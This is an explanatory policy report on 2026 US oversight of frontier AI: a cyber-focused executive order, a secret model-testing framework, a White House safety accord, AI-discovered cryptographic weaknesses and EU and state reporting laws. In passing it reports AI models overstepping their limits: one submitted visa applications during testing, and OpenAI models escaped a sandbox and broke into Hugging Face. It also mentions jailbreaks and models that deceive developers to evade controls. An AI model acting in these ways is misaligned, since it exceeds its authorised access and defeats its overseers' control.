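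### The signing that Trump called off

On May 20 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning without telling other officials. He reportedly warned that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American developers and help China. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.

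Other allies of the president wanted a stricter order. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 figures in Trump's movement had urged him to make testing mandatory. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that an early draft would have required it.

The order that Trump signed 12 days later was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on May 22, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). The main known change cut the time allowed for government review from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The law firm Jones Walker argues that this cut would have been a serious loss if the longer review had really improved safety. The firm thinks officials made the cut because they saw the review as a burden on competitiveness.

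But there were practical reasons for a shorter review. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, pointed to a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. If each review had taken 90 days, the government would have been examining about six models at any time, compared with two under a 30-day limit. Thirty days is also much longer than government testers were used to, since they had sometimes had a model for only a few days.

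### What Trump ordered

The Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is mostly about defending computer systems against AI-assisted attacks. Trump told the Pentagon and CISA to strengthen federal networks, and told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. He asked the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

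He also gave the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, which AI companies and infrastructure operators could join. Its job is to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real and decide which to patch first. This addresses a problem exposed by Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic's models were finding flaws far faster than maintainers could fix them.

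The section on frontier models creates a category called "covered frontier model" for models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold, which officials set using a classified test. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the national cyber director, the White House science adviser, the head of CISA and other Pentagon representatives. The Commerce Department is not on that list. Its standards agency, NIST, has only a consulting role in the section as a whole, although it houses CAISI, which had already evaluated more models than any other federal body is publicly known to have done.

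Trump also asked the agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

The same section rules out using it to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) interprets this clause as rejecting the idea, then circulating in Washington, of an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. But the centre also thinks the section lays the groundwork for a mandatory system.

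The clause limits only what that section authorises. Elsewhere in the order, Trump left each department's existing legal powers intact and stated that the order gives nobody a right to sue the government. Commerce could therefore use export law against Anthropic ten days later without breaching the order's wording, and Anthropic could not have sued to enforce the clause.

### How a model would go through the process

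Suppose a company called Northlight has almost finished a model called Heron. This example takes its main steps from the order and some details from accounts of the August framework in Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

1. On March 2, Northlight asks the government whether Heron is a covered frontier model. It is free not to ask. Officials reportedly want models as close to launch-ready as possible, so Northlight has waited until now.
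2. The NSA runs its classified tests, and on March 9 its director decides that Heron is above the threshold. Officials share such assessments only "as appropriate", so Northlight may not learn how close the decision was. If Heron had scored below the threshold, the process would have ended here.
3. Northlight gives the government access for the full 30 days. Heron stays in a high-security environment that keeps a detailed log of access, and even Northlight's own employees reportedly have limited use of it.
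4. On April 8, trusted partners get the model. Northlight and officials have chosen them together, and they might include a power company and several banks. They use Heron to look for flaws in their own systems.
5. Northlight releases Heron to the public on a date it chooses.

The order sets no deadline for the NSA's decision, so the week in this example is a guess. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. A Just Security article criticises press reports that described the order as a 30-day review before public release. It warns that the partners could have privileged access indefinitely, which might give the government lasting control over the market if developers agree to this.

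Suppose that on March 29 government testers find that Heron can break into a well-defended company network on its own. The order doesn't say who must tell Northlight, what Northlight must fix or who can declare the review finished, though the unpublished framework may. But if the testers report their finding promptly, no customers will lose a service they rely on, and Northlight will have about ten days to respond before the first partner receives the model, which is better than the afternoon Anthropic had in June.

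The order is much less useful if someone finds a weakness after release, because it has no procedure for that case, and no one has publicly reported one in the framework. If a customer jailbreaks Heron in its first week on sale, Northlight will be in the position Anthropic was in with Fable 5.

### The framework that only participants can read

The White House launched the clearinghouse first, on July 14, 12 days after Trump's deadline, and named it GOLD EAGLE. It said GOLD EAGLE had begun collecting reports of flaws but did not name the companies involved. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), part of a lawsuit over the new system's secrecy, argues that the clearinghouse depends on a 2015 law that shields companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. A senior official had said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" unless the law was renewed. When the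 group sued on September 1, the protections were due to expire at the end of the month, and the House and Senate had not agreed on an extension.

The agencies finished the testing framework by the August 1 deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Trump had classified the cyber test and the threshold but not the framework, so policymakers and other observers expected some details of it. A White House official would not describe the final version, saying that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

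On August 4, White House staff briefed a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, on the framework. Companies that were not invited still did not know what it contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Allied governments did not know whether they could count as "trusted partners" under the order. Seven weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request fits the order's wording if AISI counts as one of the "other trusted partners", because the order puts the US government ahead of those partners.

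According to Nolan's sources, the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the August briefing said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials from several agencies would reportedly run the review, with no single agency in charge. A developer may therefore have to satisfy several offices that disagree, as Anthropic did over Fable 5's return.

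The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Excluding the Chinese models makes little practical difference, because a voluntary American programme could hardly have made DeepSeek or Moonshot submit them. But the omission leaves American developers of open models unsure whether they can take part.

The NSA wants to see more models than the order requires developers to offer. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on August 27 that the agency had a key role in the testing programme and that its deputy director would not say which companies had joined. Asking for "all" models makes some sense, because the agency can't tell whether a model crosses the threshold until it has tested it. If developers submit only the models they expect to cross it, the NSA will miss any that turn out to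 be more capable than their developers thought.

Wider access would also give more power to the NSA, which both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. A model that finds unknown software flaws is useful for both jobs. The agency may be reluctant to repair a flaw that it can use against an adversary, and it also helps run the clearinghouse that decides which flaws to patch first. Published rules on how the NSA may use the models it tests would reassure developers, especially those with foreign customers.

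### The lawsuit for the framework

On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records, with exceptions. The nonprofit, which sues over what it sees as abuses of executive power, requested the framework's text, the terms for taking part, the names of participants and the criteria for deciding who gets early access to models. It did not ask for the classified tests or the threshold.

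The national cyber director's office said it would need more than 20 days because it had few people to search for the records. None of the agencies had produced any records by September 1, when the group sued. The group argued that it could not wait for an ordinary court timetable, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and the information would soon be out of date.

The first response came within two weeks, when the White House science office released 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had been involved.

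Later in September, Protect Democracy reached an agreement with the government. But the national cyber director's office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal was public by early November and is the latest reported development in the case. No court is publicly known to have ordered the framework's release, and by early December there was no sign that the administration had published it.

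### The September accord and the December deadlines

The administration took a more public approach to safety inside the companies. On September 29 Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being his administration's name for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, although later reports name SpaceX in place of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list, but both are already involved in government oversight of AI. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI, and Amazon reported the jailbreak that led to the June order against Anthropic.

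*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary promises about internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn these promises into binding rules.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. That evening the White House published the deadlines on X, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

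| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance |

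Oddly, the companies have to hire auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the auditors to check. Auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the board meeting is only an aim. It is also unclear how much will change at companies that already use outside reviewers. OpenAI's four outside assessors, for example, may or may not count as auditors under the accord.

The main weakness for officials is that most of this information stays with the companies. Safety teams report to managers, and board committees report to the board. None of the five published commitments requires a company to show an audit to the government. An auditor might still find a problem early enough for the company to fix it, which would reduce the chance of a sudden order. But if the company doesn't tell officials about the problem, they could know no more than before.

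In October the task force also told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traces the force's first "action" to an Anthropic model that submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman. Spotting that incident would not have required an external auditor, but officials in other departments would have wanted to hear about it quickly. A reporting channel could be more useful to them than the accord, provided developers know which incidents to report and what the task force will do with the reports.

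### How much needs to be secret?

The case for secrecy is strongest for the classified test. A developer that knew the questions and the threshold could train a model to score just below it and avoid the review. A foreign intelligence service with the same information could learn which attacks American officials fear most and which they have not thought to test. In a September 9 letter to Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups criticized the framework but conceded that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions of it. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right.

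There is also a reasonable argument for keeping some partners' names secret. A small utility with early access to a powerful hacking tool would attract thieves, and unauthorised users had already gained access to Mythos through an outside vendor. But the administration could publish the rules for choosing partners without naming them.

It is much harder to see how a hacker would benefit from the kind of information Protect Democracy wants, such as who runs the review, how long each stage may take or how a developer can dispute a result. Developers may speak more freely if the government promises to protect their trade secrets, but the government could publish terms that apply to every company without revealing any company's secrets.

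Supporters of voluntary terms say that developers will share more if officials do not threaten them. Sources at leading companies told Axios in May that they wanted to help get the new tools to defenders quickly, and that they saw a need to work with the government to avoid harsher measures. The second reason suggests that voluntary cooperation depended partly on the threat of such measures, which became more credible after the June order.

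Critics disagree about whether the system is too weak or too strong. Jones Walker argues that it has the features of oversight except "the ability to say no". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nolan that it was becoming a "de facto licensing regime". Both have a point, because the order gives officials no power to stop a release, but they showed in June that they could use other laws to do so. Developers need to know when officials might use those laws, but the administration has published nothing that explains this.

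### Favouritism and regulatory capture

No public evidence shows that officials have favoured one company over another under the framework, but outsiders would struggle to detect it if they had. Suppose officials review one company's model in five days and keep a rival's for the full 30. The rival's model might be more dangerous, or the rival might have weaker ties to the White House. Without published criteria or reasons, neither the rival nor Congress could tell which explanation was correct.

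Protect Democracy notes that two leading AI companies are reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, in offerings that could be among the largest ever. A few weeks' delay to a flagship model could affect the share price, and officials who know about the delay would have information that ordinary investors lack. Writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that the administration has a record of using its regulatory power to pit companies against one another.

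The group overstates its case in places. It says the executive branch decides which models companies may release, when and to whom, but the order leaves that decision with the developer. The group's description fits what happened in June much better than it fits the written rules.

Critics also fear regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them in their own favour. Both sides of the argument have made this charge. Jones Walker recalls that in October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". He meant that talk of danger would produce rules that only large companies could afford to follow. The groups that wrote to Trump in September thought secrecy could have the same effect, by letting the largest developers learn the rules before everyone else.

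Consulting the companies that will have to follow a rule is normal and often sensible. When US agencies write binding regulations, they usually publish a draft and let anyone comment. Three of the largest developers are known to have commented on this draft, but no smaller developer is. If only large developers were consulted, they could object to terms that would be expensive for them, but might not have raised terms that would be expensive only for a company with 50 employees.

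A small developer also has trouble preparing. It can't tell whether its next model will be covered, so it doesn't know whether to promise customers a launch in May or July. It may not have a secure facility or staff with security clearances. Large developers know whom to contact with questions, but their advantage is smaller than this suggests, since even those at the August briefing reportedly left without clear definitions.

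Being left out spares developers of open models a month's delay, which could help them catch up with the leaders, but Nolan reports a worry that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview of the framework. Nvidia, whose chief executive is a prominent advocate of open models, did send staff, but as one of the world's most valuable companies it does not represent small laboratories well.

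### Two proposals for a more predictable system

Frazier and Rozenshtein had wanted Trump to sign the order. They wrote on May 26, after the cancelled ceremony, that the draft was about as modest as a federal response could be, and that voluntary review was the most regulation this administration would accept. They accepted that the draft had drawbacks, including that officials could use the list of trusted partners to favor some companies over others. But they thought dropping it would leave in place something worse, informal access on terms that officials would set case by case.

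Frazier and Rozenshtein's main argument was that, without an orderly process, a White House under pressure would improvise its response to a frightening model and probably overreach. They wanted Congress to provide stable rules because companies and the public could not rely on a policy that one telephone call could stop. Frazier and Dean Ball had earlier proposed a similar testing period, and Rozenshtein has since joined Anthropic, according to his biography on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws*.

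Events in June supported their warning more than their remedy. Officials did improvise, and a call from Amazon's chief executive started the process. Trump had already signed the order, but it didn't help, partly because the agencies had not yet written the framework and partly because the order had no procedure for a model already on sale. A law from Congress would have to add such a procedure as well as make the review more stable.

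The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) proposes narrower changes. It objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch its mistakes. It recommends that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already do secret work for the government and do not depend on money from AI developers. Agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, a federal programme in which outside assessors check the security of cloud services.

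The federation also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does. A regional power company could then see whether it qualified and, if officials rejected it, which requirement it had failed to meet. This would ease much of the worry about favouritism without revealing anything about the classified test.

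The proposal for assessors is less complete. The research centres would be independent of developers, unlike the auditors that companies are hiring under the accord, but they depend on government sponsors, and the Pentagon would choose the centres. Even if they found a technical error in an NSA test, they might hesitate to contradict the department that funds them. An extra assessment would also take time, but the federation accepts the delay because the centres already have suitable staff and secure buildings. To help developers as well as officials, the assessors would need to give the company written findings while it still had time to respond.

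## Cryptography findings reported to governments first, November and December 2026

The August framework covers AI models, but in late 2026 officials also had to deal with discoveries that models had helped make about the cryptography that protects bank payments, private messages and state secrets. Anthropic published some of these discoveries on November 30. Anthropic and OpenAI reported others privately to the US government and have kept the details secret. The two sets were easy to confuse that week, but they concern different systems and led to very different responses.

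### Why these findings are hard to announce

Modern cryptography relies on mathematical problems that, as far as anyone knows, would take impossibly long to solve. A quicker way to solve one of them weakens every product that relies on that problem. A maintainer can fix an ordinary software flaw before anyone publishes the details, but a mathematical weakness requires every owner of an affected system to switch to a different algorithm, which can take a large organisation years.

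Officials therefore want to know early, but they can do little in secret because most of the people who must replace the systems work outside government. Naming the algorithm in a warning shows attackers where to look, but if officials leave it out, a bank or hospital won't be sure what to replace first. A mathematical result is also easier to steal than a frontier model, because it may fit on a few pages.

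Delay can do harm even before anyone can break the encryption. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an NSA warning that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later. Suppose a ministry needs three years to replace its encryption, and its messages must stay secret for ten. The last messages it sends on the old system must stay secret for ten more years, so the ministry has to start replacing that system 13 years before anyone can break it.

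Many organisations had already begun to replace their cryptography because a large enough quantum computer could break much of what is now in use, though nobody has built one yet. NIST has adopted "post-quantum" standards, which rely on problems that should be hard for quantum computers too.

### HAWK, July 2026

An earlier case that went smoothly involved HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

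The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked outside academics to check the result, given advance copies to government and industry partners, and coordinated the announcement with HAWK's developers. The developers withdrew HAWK the next day. No official is publicly known to have asked Anthropic to hold the result back.

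Publication did little harm because nobody had deployed HAWK. The result was also easy to check because, as the cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the finder of such an attack can share the code and let anyone confirm that it works. Subtler results may need formal proofs, and human experts still have to check that such a proof is about the right claim. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green welcomed the timing because the world was choosing its new algorithms and could still drop weak ones.

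### The lattice results of November 30

Anthropic's November papers were about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Lattice problems are the basis of NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. A weakness in these standards would be more serious than one in HAWK, because organisations are already moving to them.

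On November 16, two weeks before publication, Anthropic showed the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published on the same day as the papers, describes the main result as a new theoretical attack on certain lattice problems. The attack would need a large quantum computer and far more computation than the best known attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. Breaking even the weakest versions of the standards would take far more than 10^300 operations.

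The result matters because enlarging the standards in a certain way would increase their security against quantum computers much more slowly than experts had believed. CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether the improvements would make the standards easier to break in practice. Other results in the papers strengthened the case for a second type of lattice system, which is less efficient but may give attackers less to exploit.

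CIRG recommended continuing the move to the new standards, using their strongest settings where possible, and designing systems so that owners can replace one algorithm quickly. It also asked developers to share what they had tried, which systems had held up and how much effort they had spent on each.

On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Specialists outside both the company and the government had already read the papers, so the public did not have to rely on the agency's assessment alone.

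### The weaknesses that nobody has published

The second set of findings concerns cryptography now in use. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have told officials about this work since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

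Rumours reached the public before any official statement. On November 28, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) discussed speculation that AI companies were holding back results too dangerous to publish.

Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that on December 2 the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office jointly announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three offices added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". But in a separate notice the same day, the NSA told the owners of national security systems, which hold classified and military information, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat". NSA rules already gave these owners a January 1 deadline, as Otto (2026) notes in *NSA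 urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both can be true, since a weakness that nobody can exploit this year still endangers secrets that must be kept for decades. But neither statement named an algorithm, so readers could not judge how worried to be.

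Some companies outside the group that made the discoveries knew more. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that it had been "briefed on something" and urged people not to underestimate it. He told them to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most common kinds of public-key cryptography. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, notes that Prince then retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack did not find very clear. Cloudflare, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and four other large technology companies endorsed the move to post-quantum cryptography that night. British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed and said there was no immediate threat, but it is not publicly known when they learned of the discovery.

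Everyone else had to guess which systems were affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda concluded from the wording and the recommended algorithms that some common elliptic-curve systems were probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. Neither the government nor the companies have confirmed this. If he is right, attackers got a good hint from the advisory even though it didn't describe the weakness. Otherwise, some engineers may be replacing the wrong systems first.

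The price of bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell sharply that week. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that by Saturday a US official was saying people didn't need to hoard food.

### The request to pause, and the companies' reply

On December 3 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research (summarised in Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The agency had made the request some weeks earlier, before the online rumours. It wanted any further work to go to a small team that coordinated closely with it.

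Two days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when.

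Both companies had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

The companies did not mention a pause. They defended testing their models' code-breaking abilities as good practice, in the present tense, and cited the argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, interprets this as resistance to limits on such research. Yet restricting access to the findings is close to part of what the NSA reportedly asked for. The companies also withheld the dates of their discoveries, so outsiders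 cannot tell how long officials knew before the public was warned.

Later reports disagree about how far the NSA went. VandeHei wrote on December 6 that the administration had asked for a pause and that it was unclear whether every company had complied. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), citing a Reuters report of the same day, describes a shutdown that the NSA had already imposed and rules it had proposed for future research. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports of a requested pause and said that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The agency could have asked for a halt to one line of research and still truthfully denied slowing AI in general. No written request is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies were free to refuse.

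### The case for a pause and the case against

VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. The fear is reasonable, since unauthorised users had already gained access to Claude Mythos Preview. If a company stops at a partial weakness, there is no finished attack to steal, and a small team leaves fewer people to bribe or hack. A pause also gives defenders time to replace their cryptography. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which know exactly what is wrong, need until 2027 to replace theirs.

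Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, agrees about secrecy but not about slowing research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and thinks finders should handle a result carefully when defenders need time to respond. But she argues that cryptography earns trust by surviving attacks, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. She has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without one would say the same about open testing.

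The history of these findings supports her second point. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third group with a strong model could probably do so too. Officials would then have delayed only the researchers who report to them.

Whether to pause research should depend on which cryptography the researchers are testing. Defenders have already decided to replace the old systems, so they gain little from a finished attack, although knowing how close one is would help them decide what to replace first. Stopping research on the new standards could be dangerous, because the world is about to rely on them for decades and needs to find any flaw now. Anthropic published its lattice papers on November 30, which suggests that any pause did not block the publication of finished work on the new standards. Whether it covers new research on them is not public.

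The NSA is also an awkward choice to supervise the work, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. Soghoian argues that the government's process for weighing secrecy against safety is biased, and that NIST should speak for the government instead, with outside cryptographers briefed and free to talk. CIRG's work on the lattice papers shows that outside experts can review a sensitive result before publication without causing a panic, though leaks would matter much more if the weakness were in systems already in use.

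### Did early disclosure bring on the intervention?

The three cases differ mainly in how many people relied on the affected cryptography.

| | HAWK | Lattice results | Unpublished weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography affected | A candidate that nobody had deployed | New standards that organisations are adopting | Some systems in wide use |
| Who is known to have had early notice | HAWK's developers, academics, government and industry partners | Several CIRG members | US officials, and later Cloudflare |
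| Details public | July 28 | November 30 | No |
| Known US government response | None against publication | NIST stood by its standards | Public warning and a reported request to pause |

Telling officials early gave them the chance to intervene and almost certainly made the request more likely. But Anthropic also gave the government advance notice of HAWK, and no restriction is known to have followed. The danger to systems in use gave officials a reason to make the request.

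The intervention was much less severe for the developers than the June order against Claude Fable 5. They had brought the problem to officials themselves, had been discussing it for months and helped decide what the public would hear. No customer lost a product, but VandeHei reports that the NSA's public warning came sooner than the companies had expected. It is impossible to calculate how much notice the companies had, because neither the date of the request nor the date officials first raised a concern is public.

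Most other organisations had no such preparation. They learned on December 2 that an unnamed part of their security was weaker than they had thought. They then had to wait three days for the companies to say even which standards were unaffected.

The episode could also make developers more reluctant to report. A company that loses a line of research because it disclosed a finding early may report the next one later, or describe it as less serious. Officials could reduce that risk by stating which kinds of finding would lead to a pause, how long it could last and whether testing of new standards could continue.

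Officials may also have acted on early knowledge of models more often than the public cases suggest. VandeHei writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examines unreleased ones more closely than people realise, but does not name the models. If that is right, most of the government's interventions were visible only to the developer.

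## Reporting duties in law: the European Union, California and New York

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves when to tell officials about the cryptographic weaknesses their models had found. The European Union and California now make some of these decisions by law. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has also passed one, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The US federal government also imposed a reporting duty on developers for about 15 months.

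### The federal duty, 2023 to 2025

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring the Commerce Department to make developers report on their largest models. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23.

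A company had to tell Commerce which training runs it was carrying out or planning, who held the model weights, how it protected them, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. Officials could therefore have heard about a model while it was still in training, months before any government tester could use it.

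In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. What companies had reported by then is not public. Congress had never voted on the duty, so a new president could end it without Congress. The testing framework of August 2026 replaced it with only a voluntary arrangement.

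### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or of learning that the model will pass it, so the notice can arrive before training ends. The developer may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite passing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk without a notice from the developer, for example after a warning from its scientific panel.

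Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice gives the details, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show that it complies in another way.

Signatories send two kinds of document to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A framework describes in general terms how the company manages risk. A Model Report covers a single model and gives test results and the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim version. The AI Office may therefore get its first detailed account of a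 model on launch day, when AISI has often already had the model for several days.

Under the Code, the deadline for a first report of a serious incident depends on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

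The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million. The Commission did not yet have these powers in the spring, when it had to negotiate with Anthropic over access to Mythos.

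The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of any demand for information, and it can open talks with the developer before requiring it to withdraw a model. The Act therefore provides a procedure for models already on sale, unlike the American order of June 2.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its stricter duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) copies much of SB 53.

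| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Advance notice | Within two weeks of a model's passing the threshold | None | Disclosure statement from each large developer, renewed every two years |
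| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Risks from internal use | Mainly the general framework | Confidential summaries every three months | Confidential summaries every three months |
| Highest penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

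The quarterly summaries are unusual because they cover models the public may never see. California exempts the summaries from its public-records law, which gives companies less reason to leave information out. But a developer can replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one.

California's duty to report a "critical safety incident" is much narrower than the name suggests, because it covers only four kinds of event. Two kinds, tampering with or stealing model weights and losing control of a model, count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis for the California Assembly describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

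SB 53's first big test came in July 2026, after OpenAI's internal models broke into Hugging Face. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local. In August, an official from the emergency office told state legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had contacted law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The spokesperson did not name the authorities, and SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to contact them.

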